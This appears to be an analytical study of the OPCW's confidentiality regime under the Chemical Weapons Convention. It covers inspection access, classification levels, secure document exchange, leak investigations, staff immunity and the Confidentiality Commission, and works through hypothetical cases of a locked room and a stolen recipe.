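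Under paragraph 8, inspectors may request only the information they need for their mandate, and must not record information they come across by accident if it has nothing to do with compliance. If an inspector at the ink factory walks past a whiteboard with next year's prices on it, she must not write them down. But she may well remember them, as the Monsanto engineer at Luling presumably would have, and then only the ban on disclosure protects the company.

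An inspector who complies with the ban on notes could still carry a chemical residue out of the building. In its Policy, the OPCW counts samples, dust and used filters as information, and warns that even clothes and personal belongings can become sources of it.

### What a government may hide

At the site, inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will do the job. They must also consider any proposals the government makes, at any stage of the visit, for protecting sensitive equipment or information unrelated to chemical weapons (paragraph 14). Facility agreements can settle many of these details beforehand (paragraph 16). Inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the Technical Secretariat must put a report into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone outside the Secretariat other than the inspected country (paragraph 17).

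Paragraph 13 contains the central compromise. States Parties may protect their secrets by whatever measures "they deem necessary", as long as they still prove compliance as the treaty requires. A government can also point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. According to the US analysis, similar rights appear in the rules for challenge inspections, but paragraph 13 extends them to all inspections.

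The government thus chooses how to protect a secret, but it does not choose how much it has to prove. The 1991 draft that Greco examined had allowed protective measures by governments "provided that they comply and demonstrate compliance with their obligations". The final version adds that they must do so in accordance with the relevant articles and the Verification Annex. That was a useful change, because a general duty to prove one's innocence could mean almost anything. How much a government must show now depends on the rules for the type of site:

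| Type of site | A room in the declared plant | A room elsewhere on the site |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Inspectors have a general right of access, subject to any facility agreement | They may ask to enter to clear up an ambiguity; the facility agreement applies or, without one, managed access |
| Schedule 3 | Inspectors have a general right of access | Only as far as inspectors and government agree |
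| Unlisted organic chemicals | The government may manage access | Only as far as inspectors and government agree |

### One locked room

Suppose the ink maker blends its thiodiglycol in one building and develops new dyes in a locked room across the yard, and has no facility agreement. The inspectors find that the stock is 2 tonnes short and that someone has been wheeling drums across the yard, so they ask to see the room. The manager refuses, because a competitor would pay well to know what is inside.

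The manager's refusal has no force under the treaty. He has to persuade the official from the National Authority, who can then tell the inspectors that the government considers the room sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors still have the right to ask for an ambiguity to be clarified, and the government's representative must provide what is needed to remove it.

Since there is no facility agreement, the rules of managed access apply. The government can negotiate how much the inspectors see, but if it gives them less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question by other means. It might let them look in from the doorway with the dye equipment covered, or admit only one inspector. It might allow a sample, on condition that the analysis shows only whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It could also keep the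 room shut and produce invoices for the missing 2 tonnes, which, if convincing, would largely remove the need to see the room.

If the official rejects every alternative, the inspectors cannot force their way in. They can ask for a photograph of the building, and they must notify the Technical Secretariat immediately. The Convention requires their report to include the unresolved question and describe how well the government cooperated. The government can attach its own comments. The Director-General then asks the government for clarification and, if the uncertainty remains, informs the Executive Council.

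The Council has 41 member governments. It consults the country concerned and can ask it to correct the problem by a set date. If that fails, the Council can inform all States Parties, bring the matter to the Conference or recommend further measures. In grave and urgent cases, it must take the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. Decisions of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes.

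Greco had asked in 1991 who would make the final decision if a government and the inspectors disagreed about a challenge inspection. For the ink maker's room, the government decides whether the inspectors may enter, and the Council decides whether to treat a refusal as a failure to comply. The inspectors only report. In its Policy, the OPCW tells them to respect a refusal that is "consistent with the State Party's rights and obligations", but this is little help when the two sides disagree about what those rights and obligations are.

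This puts some pressure on a government with nothing to hide. Refusing access to a room leaves an uncertainty on the record that the government could often remove by letting inspectors look in from the doorway. A government that is hiding something has less reason to cooperate, and delay helps it. A Schedule 2 inspection lasts at most 96 hours and the other two kinds 24 hours, unless the government agrees to extend them. Someone could empty the room in an afternoon, long before 28 governments agreed on a response.

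### Rights that belong to governments

The manager needs the official because nearly every right in the annex belongs to a State Party. A company cannot designate its own data as confidential or object to an inspector, and it has no right to propose that inspectors take a different route through its plant. All of this goes through its government, usually through the National Authority. Companies also cannot bring a complaint in their own name under the procedures for leaks in paragraphs 18 to 23.

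For most companies this is probably tolerable, since their governments want to protect valuable industries and can give them rights under national law. But governments and companies do not always want the same thing. A government anxious to avoid an uncertainty in the report might tell the ink maker to open the room. It could even consent to the release of the company's information, because paragraph 2(c) requires only the State Party's consent. Greco doubted that the annex should refer to companies directly. He suggested a milder alternative, that governments should take companies' suggestions into account where necessary, but the final annex does not include this either.

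### Whether secrecy protects cheats

One objection to the annex is that confidentiality rules let a cheat hide and prevent outsiders from noticing. A government running a secret nerve agent workshop could describe it just as an ink maker would describe its dye room, as sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors outside the door may not be able to tell the false claim from the true one. An entire annex on secrecy also seems to conflict with the principle, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in December 1988, that verification would benefit from greater openness.

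The treaty's main answer is the proviso in paragraph 13. The rules on challenge inspections add that a government may not conceal a violation by using its rights to limit access. The OPCW's Policy applies the same principle to confidential information in general, and bars governments from labelling information confidential to avoid demonstrating compliance. Its drafters argued that secrecy and proof of compliance need not conflict. They distinguished three kinds of information: what the OPCW needs for its work, unrelated information that a government shows to prove compliance or discloses by accident, and unrelated information that it may withhold.

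These distinctions are sensible, but a cheat would lie about which kind of information was behind the door. The ban on concealing violations has the same weakness, since nobody can enforce it without first suspecting a violation. The duty to offer another form of proof is more useful. A cheat who keeps the inspectors out of the workshop still has to account for the missing 2 tonnes, and false invoices must match both the buyer's and the seller's records. The German and French trials suggest that this can work when an inspection depends on quantities. It is less reassuring where a cheat could hide a small amount of an undeclared agent without leaving a gap in the accounts.

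The treaty provides much less for public scrutiny. Governments get declarations and general reports, and the Council hears of unresolved doubts, but inspection reports are confidential. The public receives only general information unless a government consents to more, so Greco's worry about excessive secrecy applies here too. However, the OPCW cannot publish a plant's details for residents and journalists without also giving them to the company's competitors. It could publish more about refusals without revealing any recipe, for example by naming the site and stating whether inspectors had entered every room they asked to see. The annex gives someone who lives next to the ink factory no right to this information.

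## How the OPCW classifies and handles confidential information

The Confidentiality Annex required the OPCW to sort confidential information by sensitivity, but it did not name the levels or explain how staff should copy, store or send documents. The countries that had signed the treaty left this to a Preparatory Commission, which began work in 1993 to get the OPCW ready. Its Expert Group on Confidentiality agreed the rules in parts over several sessions. According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995), the group, chaired by Antony Taubman of Australia, combined these parts into a single draft that June. The group left open how national courts might deal with a leak and who would compensate the victim, both of which mattered a good deal to companies.

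The Preparatory Commission adopted the draft in July 1995 and applied it to its own work. Officials therefore had almost two years of practice with the rules before inspections began. The OPCW adopted the Policy on Confidentiality on 16 May 1997, 17 days after the treaty took effect and shortly before governments' first declarations were due.

The OPCW (2005) made the first substantial changes, nearly six years after its Executive Council had asked for a review. The original text assigned several tasks to an unnamed "designated confidentiality unit", which the amendments identified as the Office of Confidentiality and Security. The amendments also moved the first check of an incoming document to whichever unit receives it, gave auditing to a separate Office of Internal Oversight, and allowed staff to put sensitive information in a confidential annex to an otherwise unclassified document.

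A task force on confidentiality prompted the next revision. The OPCW (2017) replaced wording about tapes and diskettes and made clear that the rules for staff also bind consultants and contractors. It extended the rights of inspected countries to countries involved in other operations, such as fact-finding missions. This is still the latest version listed on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page.

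### Three levels of secrecy

The Policy has three classification levels, each with a test based on the harm that unauthorised disclosure could do to the treaty, a country, a company or an individual.

| Level | What disclosure would do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
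| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Facility agreements, inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished information about production processes, general cost data |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples and their results, process flow diagrams, site photographs, reaction conditions, lists of customers and the amounts they bought |

Classification also depends on how much disclosure could help a competitor. A reactor temperature would normally be Highly Protected, while a more general description of the same process might be only Protected.

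The tests are imprecise because the Policy does not define "substantial" or "serious", in money or otherwise. The wording is also inconsistent across the levels, since Restricted and Highly Protected depend on harm that "would" follow, and Protected on harm that "may". Under a literal reading, a document that might ruin a small company, but probably would not, belongs in Protected. Officials can rely on the examples instead, but the most common document, a company's annual declaration, appears in the examples for all three levels. The company's government decides which level applies.

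Information below the Restricted level is unclassified but not automatically public. In its guide for National Authorities, the OPCW (2008) assured governments that its staff strictly control even the unclassified papers that governments send, and cannot release them to the public without the sender's consent. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, Melono (2024), announced a new marking, OPCW OFFICIAL, for all unclassified material. The marking was introduced for uniformity and did not change the procedures for the three classified levels.

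### Who sets the level, and who can change it

A government chooses the classification level for the confidential information it supplies. If information looks confidential but has no marking, the Director-General or a delegate assigns a provisional level and asks the government to confirm or change it. Staff in The Hague propose levels for the documents they write, and the Director-General makes the final decision.

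OPCW staff have limited freedom in classifying what they write, because much of it draws on information from governments. A summary must normally be classified at least as highly as its most sensitive source, unless the government concerned agrees to a lower level. Sometimes it needs a higher level, because combining sources can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. For instance, an analyst who compares a plant's output with its purchases of raw material may be able to work out its yield.

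During an inspection, information may need protection before anyone has had time to classify it. For example, a manager might open a cabinet to find a stock record, and an inspector might notice an unmarked recipe beside it. Under the OPCW's Policy, the inspector must treat the recipe as Highly Protected until the government tells her otherwise. The same default applies to an inspection report whose sensitivity the government has not made clear. This is a sensible precaution, since a manager busy with an inspection cannot be expected to label everything in the building.

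A classification level lasts indefinitely unless the government sets an end date. A government can change the level of its own information by asking, although the Director-General may first discuss the consequences. Other governments that have received the document, and OPCW staff from branch head upwards, can also request a change if they have a clear operational need. But nobody can lower or remove the level of a government's information without that government's written consent, even when the information is inside a document that OPCW staff wrote.

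### Who may read it

A document's classification level determines how carefully the OPCW guards it, but access depends on whether a person needs the information for their work, a principle officially called "need to know". A senior official who works on old military stockpiles has no right to see even a Restricted paper about an ink factory, while a junior analyst who checks that factory's declarations may need to read a Highly Protected one.

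Only certain senior managers can grant access to confidential information, and rank alone does not entitle anyone to it. For Protected and Highly Protected material, the managers must link access to the employee's duties. For Highly Protected material, they must also give permission in writing, case by case. The Director-General settles disputes about who needs to know. The OPCW also keeps a register of the staff who regularly see confidential information about each country.

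The OPCW can share confidential information outside the Technical Secretariat, for example with a laboratory that analyses samples or an expert helping with a particular task, if the Director-General or a designated senior official approves. The recipients must sign secrecy agreements, and the OPCW must notify the country concerned. The OPCW should give recipients only as much information as the task requires.

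Under the Policy, other governments have an unconditional need to know the data that the treaty entitles them to, so marking the ink maker's declaration Highly Protected does not keep that data from them. They routinely receive a redacted version, which the OPCW distributes twice a year. The redaction presumably removes some of the details that companies worry about most.

### A diagram that stays and a report that leaves

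Suppose inspectors at the ink factory want to follow the thiodiglycol from its drums to the finished ink. The manager has a process flow diagram, which shows the vessels, the pipes between them and where each ingredient enters. The inspectors need only part of this information, all of which would interest a competitor.

If an official from the National Authority asks for a diagram to stay at the factory, the inspectors study it there and must guard it at least as carefully as a Highly Protected document. When they leave, it goes into a locked cabinet, where a later team can consult it. It never receives a file number in The Hague, because the OPCW's classification system covers information that the organisation acquires or produces, and the inspectors have only looked at the diagram. The facility agreement, if there is one, should still specify how sensitive such papers are.

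This is probably the strongest protection in the Policy. Neither a hacker who broke into the OPCW's computers nor a dishonest clerk would find the diagram. But an analyst who has a question about it six months later cannot check it without going through the government or waiting for another inspection. Someone at the factory might also alter the diagram in the meantime. The French report of 1989 had recommended a container that neither side could open alone, but the Confidentiality Annex mentions only lock and key. The Policy adds that storage at a plant should meet the OPCW's minimum standards as far as practicable.

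The inspection report has to leave the site because the OPCW needs a record of what its inspectors found. The government can argue that a fact is irrelevant and should be left out of the preliminary findings, but it cannot keep the fact out if the inspectors still consider it relevant after full consultation. It can still choose the level of protection. The inspectors must give the government copies of the material they have gathered, and they need its consent to remove from the site any confidential material they have not copied for it.

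Most inspection reports would be Protected. But if one page lists the ink maker's customers and what each bought, that page is probably Highly Protected, and so the whole report must be too. The inspectors can mark each paragraph separately or move the customer list to a confidential annex. The complete report keeps its classification, but the less sensitive parts become easier to share.

In The Hague, staff register the report and normally store it under a code number. The filing system must record everyone who sees the report, with the date and time. Because the report is Highly Protected, the OPCW must also be able to tell who has it at any moment.

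An analyst who wants a copy of a confidential document must get the registered consent of an authorised senior colleague, unless a standing order covers it. The colleague can require someone to watch the copying. Staff number each copy and record who receives it. They return spare copies to a filing clerk, who files or destroys each one and records which they did.

A confidential report stored on a computer belongs on the OPCW's classified network. Staff log on under their own names so that nobody can read a file under a colleague's name, and the system keeps a record for auditors. Only staff with clearance can use the network's servers and printers, and someone must supervise any repairs to them. The offices where staff process declarations and inspection reports also have special access controls.

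The report may stay in the archive for a very long time. Unless its classification has an end date or a review leads to declassification, it could easily remain classified after the factory has closed. The OPCW reviews old records from time to time, partly to reduce how much it stores, but it needs the government's written consent to declassify this report. If it decides to destroy the report instead, its procedures must provide for witnesses and a record of the destruction.

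These measures make it difficult to read or copy a document without leaving a trace. They are less useful against an authorised reader who remembers a number and repeats it in conversation. To prevent this, the OPCW relies mainly on secrecy agreements, training and the threat of an investigation.

### From room B.12 to encrypted files

For years, embassies delivered confidential documents to the OPCW by hand. Under the OPCW's 2008 guide, an embassy would make an appointment by telephone, and an accredited diplomat would bring the document to room B.12 at headquarters. Two staff members there would check the diplomat's identity card, take the document and sign for it. Governments were not supposed to use ordinary mail, couriers, e-mail or insecure fax machines. If they did, the OPCW would protect the document once it arrived but could not guarantee that nobody had read it on the way.

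The procedure for collecting a document was similar. If the title was secret, the OPCW sent the embassy a fax saying only that "a document" was ready. At official meetings, each country received one copy of each confidential paper, and OPCW staff were not allowed to make a second copy for it.

These precautions made leaks in transit less likely, but they were slow. A government had to send its papers to The Hague, traditionally by diplomatic pouch, and delays could hold up declarations and the planning of inspections. In 2014 the OPCW therefore introduced the Secure Information Exchange System (SIX) for sending encrypted documents.

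The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) sets out the current terms for using the system. Each government can register up to four users. Users encrypt a document before uploading it, and the system records everything they do. The sender chooses the classification level, and the system can carry documents up to Highly Protected, including inspection reports. A user can recall a file sent by mistake. The accompanying e-mail is not encrypted, so a careless user could disclose confidential information in it.

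Use of SIX is optional. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 69 States Parties, just over a third of the total, had registered by 21 April 2026. They seem to include many of the more active ones, since 42 of the 72 annual declarations on past activities received by that date had come through the system, compared with 40 of 77 a year earlier. Eleven laboratories that analyse samples also used it.

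The OPCW is also sending more information to countries through SIX. In 2025 it used the system to give 35 countries their redacted declarations and to notify 44 countries of mismatches in declared transfers, for example where an exporter and an importer had reported different quantities. But only two countries received the annual report on verification through SIX.

Encryption protects the ink maker's declaration better than a courier would, but a digital file is easier to copy than a single numbered paper copy. Once an official abroad downloads and decrypts the file, its safety depends on that official and on the security of the computers used by that official's government. The ink maker's own government cannot avoid this risk by staying out of SIX, because the 2025 terms let the OPCW send registered users classified information about countries that have not registered.

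### Telling outsiders, and checking the staff

Under the Policy, "release" means disclosure to anyone outside the OPCW and its member governments, including journalists, other international organisations and countries that have not joined the treaty. Sharing a document with another State Party therefore does not count as release.

The Director-General can publish unclassified information about how the treaty is working if it does not refer to a particular country. The same goes for basic facts about the OPCW itself, other than security and personnel matters. Unclassified information about a country can be published only if that country requests or agrees to it. Releasing a declassified document therefore requires a separate decision. The OPCW's media policy (OPCW, 2017) includes an indicative list of subjects the organization may routinely discuss with reporters.

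The rules for releasing classified information are stricter. For example, the Executive Council might want to take a serious case of suspected cheating to the United Nations, with evidence that includes a company's sales records. If the country the records concern agrees, the OPCW can release them. Otherwise, the Director-General drafts a proposal, removes unnecessary confidential details and seeks the country's written consent, and the Council or the Conference decides whether to release the records. The country may not withhold consent to escape its treaty obligations.

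The OPCW must also confirm that the recipient needs the information and can protect it. It can attach conditions, such as a date for returning the papers. It could also show the sales records on a screen during a meeting instead of handing out copies. This gives the ink maker some protection, although a diplomat could still write down what is on the screen.

Two offices in the Technical Secretariat are responsible for the confidentiality rules. The Office of Confidentiality and Security, part of the Director-General's office, protects information and communications systems and helps governments and staff apply the rules. The Office of Internal Oversight audits how well the rules work. Until 2005, the Policy said only that the Secretariat should audit itself and keep the auditing separate from the unit running the confidentiality system.

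A separate auditor is better than having the security office assess its own work, but both offices belong to the organisation whose conduct is being checked. The Director-General reports every year to the governments in the Conference on how the system is working. Companies depend on their governments to read that report and ask difficult questions about it.

### The country with no name

South Korea has used its right to secrecy to keep even its name out of the OPCW's reports on the destruction of chemical weapons. The reports name the other countries that declared stockpiles but call South Korea only "a State Party". IDSA (2021), an Indian defence institute, lists it among the eight countries that declared chemical weapons, and Forman and Kelle (2022) name it as one of three such countries in the Asia-Pacific region, along with Russia and the United States.

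Official documents do not name South Korea as a country that declared chemical weapons, but the secret has been poorly kept elsewhere. While Russia and the United States were still destroying their weapons, the NZ Herald reported OPCW figures showing that Albania, India and "a third country" had finished, and added that the third was believed to be South Korea. The OPCW also published the total weight of all declared agents, so anyone who knew the other countries' declared amounts could estimate South Korea's by subtraction.

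The OPCW must protect confidential information even after it becomes public. If a country's identity is confidential, staff must avoid naming it in public until its government consents, even if newspapers have already done so. This looks rather silly, but it should reassure companies, because an organisation this strict about a country's name is unlikely to release a catalyst recipe on request.

Secrecy also did not prevent verification in this case. OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of the stockpile, and other governments were entitled to the data they needed to be assured of it. The public, however, could learn that a country had given up its chemical weapons but had to rely on journalists and researchers to find out which one.

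### Does the OPCW classify too much?

The case of South Korea makes it plausible that governments mark too much as secret, and the rules encourage them to. An official who chooses too low a level may be responsible for a leak, but choosing too high a level just causes some inconvenience for people in The Hague. Staff must favour secrecy when in doubt, and a single sensitive paragraph raises the level of an entire document. The level then lasts until the government that supplied the information lowers it, which that government usually has little reason to do.

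The Restricted level is also very broad. It can include administrative papers if publishing them "might hamper" the OPCW's effectiveness. That wording could cover many memos that would embarrass the organization.

Numbers from SIX appear to support the charge. Governments had sent 2,588 documents through it by April 2026, and only 13.8 per cent were unclassified. A year earlier, the share was 14.8 per cent of 2,338 documents. These figures imply that only about 11 of the 250 documents sent in between, or roughly 4 per cent, were unclassified.

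This is weaker evidence of overclassification than it seems, because governments use SIX when they have secrets to send and can send unclassified letters by ordinary e-mail. Most of the documents were declarations or corrections to them, and many of those contain the sort of company data that the Confidentiality Annex was meant to protect. To find out whether governments overclassify, someone would have to read a sample of the classified documents and judge how much harm disclosing each one could do. Independent researchers cannot do this because the documents are classified.

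If documents are classified too highly, OPCW staff work more slowly, because they need permission to copy a Highly Protected document that perhaps should have been Restricted. They may also become less careful with the documents that deserve the highest marking if everything has it. Overclassification does not deprive other governments of the data they are entitled to, or give a plant any additional right to turn inspectors away.

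The main harm is probably to the public. But lowering the classification markings would help outsiders little unless governments also agreed to publish more, since the OPCW needs a country's consent to release even unclassified details about that country.

The Policy allows for regular reviews of old markings, partly to improve understanding of how verification works, and calls for general information to be released in a form that reveals no secrets. But a review cannot lower the marking on a government's information without that government's consent. A default end date would help more than these reviews. If a declaration became unclassified after, say, 20 years unless the government renewed its marking, officials would have to decide which secrets were still worth keeping. A company that expected to use a process for decades could ask its government to renew the marking.

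## What happens after a leak and who bears the loss

Paragraphs 18 to 23 of the Confidentiality Annex oblige the Director-General to investigate leaks and punish the staff responsible, allow national courts to try serious cases, and create a commission for disputes. They also free the OPCW from liability for what its staff disclose. The OPCW sets out the detailed procedure in its confidentiality policy.

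### Breaches and violations

A breach of confidentiality is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, regardless of intent or consequences. An inspector who mentions a plant's reaction temperature at a dinner party commits a breach even if no one there has a use for the information. This broad definition suits companies, because it may take years to find out whether a competitor has used a secret.

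The Policy also defines a wider offence, a "violation of obligations", which means disregarding the rules for handling confidential information in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure. An analyst who leaves a Highly Protected report on a train has committed a violation even if a cleaner throws it away unread. The two offences overlap a good deal, but the wider one is easier to prove because the OPCW can establish that the analyst lost the report without finding out who picked it up.

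### From allegation to report

If a State Party alleges a breach, the Director-General must promptly investigate. The allegation should be in writing and, if possible, describe what was leaked, when and where, and the damage. The Director-General must also investigate without an allegation if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, meaning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The suspect may be an OPCW employee, a contractor, an outside expert with authorised access or a government official.

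A company cannot force an investigation. It can write to the Director-General, who may decide that a well-documented letter is sufficient indication of a breach. If the company's government alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate.

The investigation starts with a preliminary review to determine whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to conclude that a violation had occurred. An e-mail in which an inspector offers to sell a recipe would be enough, but a company's complaint that a rival cut its prices two months after an inspection probably would not be enough alone. If there is no prima facie case, the Director-General can close the investigation.

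If there is an investigation and the leak affects a State Party, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council that the investigation is under way, but can give details only with that country's consent. Investigators can examine documents, interview staff in confidence, and consult governments and company representatives nominated by those governments. They can also ask a government how it handled the information. Staff must answer factual questions about their work, but investigators may not use coercion. The Policy also gives them no power to search a suspect's home or bank account, so they would need a national police force to do that.

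Meanwhile, once there is a prima facie case against a serving employee, the OPCW begins procedures to restrict what that person can do and limit further damage. It can take away certain duties, block access to information, stop the employee's pay or, in serious cases, suspend the employee. It must send a registered letter giving the reasons for the decision and explaining how to challenge it. If a government appears to be responsible, the Director-General can only propose protective measures for the Executive Council to decide on.

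The investigation has no deadline, and a rival could be using the secret while it continues. If it takes more than three months, the Director-General should send an interim report on the steps taken and the reasons for the delay to everyone who will receive the full final report, except the people under investigation. If the obstacles are too great, the Director-General can end the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case.

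The final report comes in two versions. The full version sets out the facts in detail and goes only to those directly involved, including the accused employee and the government that complained. The modified version omits confidential material and irrelevant private details about staff. Any State Party can ask for the modified version, and the Director-General summarises it in an annual report to the Conference. The Policy does not list the company as a recipient of either version, so the company would probably have to ask its government what the investigators found.

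A report that finds a breach should assess how serious it was, taking into account whether the person acted deliberately, how much damage resulted and whether anyone profited. If there was no breach or violation, the report should clear the accused.

### Punishing staff

The Director-General must discipline a serving employee who is responsible for a leak, but the employee can appeal. Dojas, a former legal adviser to the OPCW, explains in *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* that such appeals can go as far as the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies.

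The OPCW has less power over former staff. It can censure them in writing, bar them from future employment or take away financial entitlements, such as those from its staff savings scheme, the Provident Fund. The buyer of a valuable trade secret could easily offer more than these savings are worth.

These penalties may deter leaks, but they do not compensate the company.

### Who has immunity and who can lift it

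Under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" that its staff commit. The OPCW also has immunity from lawsuits. In the Netherlands, according to Dojas, this immunity covers its official activities, except for some road accidents and for deaths or injuries that it causes there. These exceptions don't cover leaks, so a company whose recipe has leaked cannot sue.

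Staff have immunity of their own, so that governments cannot use the courts to pressure them. Inspectors have the immunities of diplomats while they are in the inspected country. After they leave, they remain immune there only for what they did in their official duties.

At headquarters, senior staff, from grade P-5 upwards, have the same immunity as diplomats, while staff at P-4 and below are immune from criminal prosecution only for acts within their duties. Selling secrets is not part of an inspector's duties, so a Dutch prosecutor might be able to charge a junior inspector without the OPCW's permission. But a defence lawyer would certainly argue that immunity applies because the inspector learned the secret through official work.

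Paragraph 20 of the Confidentiality Annex allows the Director-General to waive an employee's immunity in cases of serious breach. The OPCW's confidentiality policy also requires the investigation to have established individual responsibility and that the breach caused damage. An inspector caught selling a company's recipe before the buyer could use it might therefore keep immunity. The Director-General can also waive the immunity of former staff for what they did while employed, and the person concerned may be able to appeal.

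The agreement between the OPCW and the Netherlands is stricter in one respect. Dojas notes that it makes waiver a duty as well as a right where immunity would obstruct justice, as long as waiving it would not harm the OPCW's interests. That condition gives the OPCW plenty of room to refuse. If the dispute concerns the Director-General, the Executive Council considers it. Each staff member signs a secrecy agreement that mentions waiver, prosecution and liability for damages.

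A waiver of immunity is useful only if a national court can hear the case. Suppose a Brazilian inspector learns a recipe in Germany and sells it in Singapore. The Policy calls on States Parties to make prosecution possible, but each decides whether its courts have jurisdiction. Each of the three countries might leave the case to the others. If the inspector has moved to a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can do little more than ask the Council or the Conference for authority to encourage that country's government to act.

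As for the company's losses, the Policy still sets no rule on compensation and leaves the matter to States Parties.

### The Confidentiality Commission

Paragraph 23 creates a "Commission for the settlement of disputes related to confidentiality" to consider breaches that involve both a State Party and the OPCW. It has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them and the Conference appoints them to two-year terms, up to three in a row. They serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries, and their backgrounds can include law, mediation, data security and the chemical industry. They may not hold another office in the OPCW or have financial ties to it.

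The OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997) records the members' concern that using the Technical Secretariat as a registry could look like a conflict of interest in cases involving the OPCW. They asked for an outside registry, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, took on the work. Melono dates the agreement to 1998.

The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) sets the rules for proceedings. These rules still apply in substance, because the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) only updated cross-references. The Director-General or a government can bring a case about a breach involving the OPCW. Two governments can bring a dispute between themselves, and the Conference can refer other disputes. A company cannot start a case, but the Commission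 may hear a third party with a "substantial interest" in one, which should include the owner of a stolen recipe.

The claimant describes the leak, estimates the damage and names the remedy it wants. The other side has 30 days to reply, and the Commission's chair must offer mediation within another 21 days. The mediator, a member of the Commission, looks for a settlement that both sides can accept. If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing to establish the facts. If both sides agree to conciliation, the Commission appoints a panel of five members to recommend terms, and each side may choose one of the five.

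The Commission issues a report within 30 days of the end of the hearing on whether there was a breach, who was responsible, how much damage it caused and what should happen next. The parties must respond to the recommendations by a set date but may reject them. They also bear the costs of the case.

A binding decision requires arbitration, which both sides must agree to. The OPCW's Policy mentions arbitration only for disputes between two States Parties, but the operating procedures also refer to arbitration rules for disputes between a state and an international organisation, which suggests that the OPCW could agree to it too. The OPCW would have little reason to agree, and the arbitrators would still have to take paragraph 22 into account. A government that brings a case against the OPCW can realistically expect, at most, an authoritative finding that an inspector leaked the recipe and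 that the company lost a certain sum. This could be useful in negotiations or in a lawsuit against someone else, but it would not oblige the OPCW to pay.

By May 2016, nobody had asked the Commission to settle a dispute (OPCW, 2016). Its members practise on invented cases instead. Melono announced that in the 2024 exercise they would rehearse conciliation and arbitration, with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration for the first time.

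### A stolen recipe

Suppose an inspector memorises a catalyst recipe while inspecting a chemical plant and sells it to a foreign competitor for $1 million. The competitor undercuts the plant's owner, which loses $50 million in profits over the next few years. Then a former employee of the competitor sends the owner the e-mail in which the inspector offered to sell the recipe.

The company takes the e-mail to its National Authority, and the government alleges a breach. The investigators confirm the sale, and the Director-General dismisses the inspector and waives immunity. The system has worked about as well as it can for the company, which still has to find someone to pay the $50 million.

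| Possible defendant | Can the company sue? | What it might recover |
|---|---|---|
| The OPCW | No, because of paragraph 22 and the OPCW's immunity | Nothing |
| The inspector | Yes, after a waiver, in a court with jurisdiction | Whatever the inspector owns |
| The competitor | Yes, where the law protects trade secrets | Possibly the full loss, if the company can prove the theft |
| The company's own government | Only if national law allows it | Depends on that law |
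| The inspector's home government | Probably not, because the inspector worked for the OPCW | Probably nothing |

The inspector is the easiest party to sue but cannot cover the company's loss. If the inspector's house, savings and proceeds from selling the leaked information total $1.5 million, the company can recover at most 3 per cent of what it lost.

The company's best chance of compensation is to sue the competitor, which has more money and no immunity. But the company has to prove that the competitor used the stolen recipe. The e-mail would help, and the best supporting evidence may be in the OPCW's records in The Hague, which show who inspected the plant and who read the files. Dojas explains that the OPCW's archives are inviolable, so a court cannot seize them. The OPCW could choose to release the records under its own procedures, but the company has no right to demand them. The full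 investigation report may also be classified, which would restrict how the government can use it. Even good evidence may not be enough if the competitor is in a country that does little to enforce trade secret law.

The company could then seek compensation from its own government, which had obliged it to admit the inspector. A 1998 US law allows some such claims. Elsewhere, the company may have to rely on general rules about when the state must compensate businesses, and those rules were not written with treaty inspectors in mind.

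The government can do several things that the company cannot. It can demand the investigation, press for a waiver and prosecute the inspector if its courts have jurisdiction. If it is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report, it can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission, and it can propose changes to the Policy to prevent another leak. It can also compensate the company from its own budget, but it has no procedure to force the OPCW to pay compensation.

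If the recipe had instead leaked from a foreign ministry that had received it from the OPCW, paragraph 22 would not protect the ministry's government, because it protects only the OPCW. Under the OPCW's Policy, the breach could count as that government's own, and the company's government could demand compensation from it. The two governments could also agree to binding arbitration, although a government that expected to lose would probably refuse. The company might therefore have a better chance of compensation after a leak by a foreign official than after one by an inspector.

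### Should the OPCW have to pay?

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed draft articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation that breaks an international obligation must make full reparation for the injury. It is responsible for what its agents do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An inspector who sells a recipe for personal gain may not be acting in an official capacity, so the OPCW might escape responsibility even without paragraph 22. An inspector who carelessly discloses the recipe in a briefing is more clearly acting in an official capacity.

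Special rules also take precedence over the draft articles, and paragraph 22 appears to be one. *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* examines whether the paragraph departs from general international law, starting from the hypothesis that liability for leaks depends on the Convention's own confidentiality rules.

The limits of the exemption are less clear. Suppose colleagues had warned for a year that the inspector was offering secrets for sale, and the OPCW had done nothing. The company's government could argue that the OPCW had failed in its own duty under Article VIII to take every precaution, and that paragraph 22 covers only breaches by members of staff. The wording allows this argument, but it would be a risky basis for a $50 million claim. Organisations act through their staff, so almost any leak could be redescribed as a failure of management, and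 paragraph 22 would then give the OPCW very little protection.

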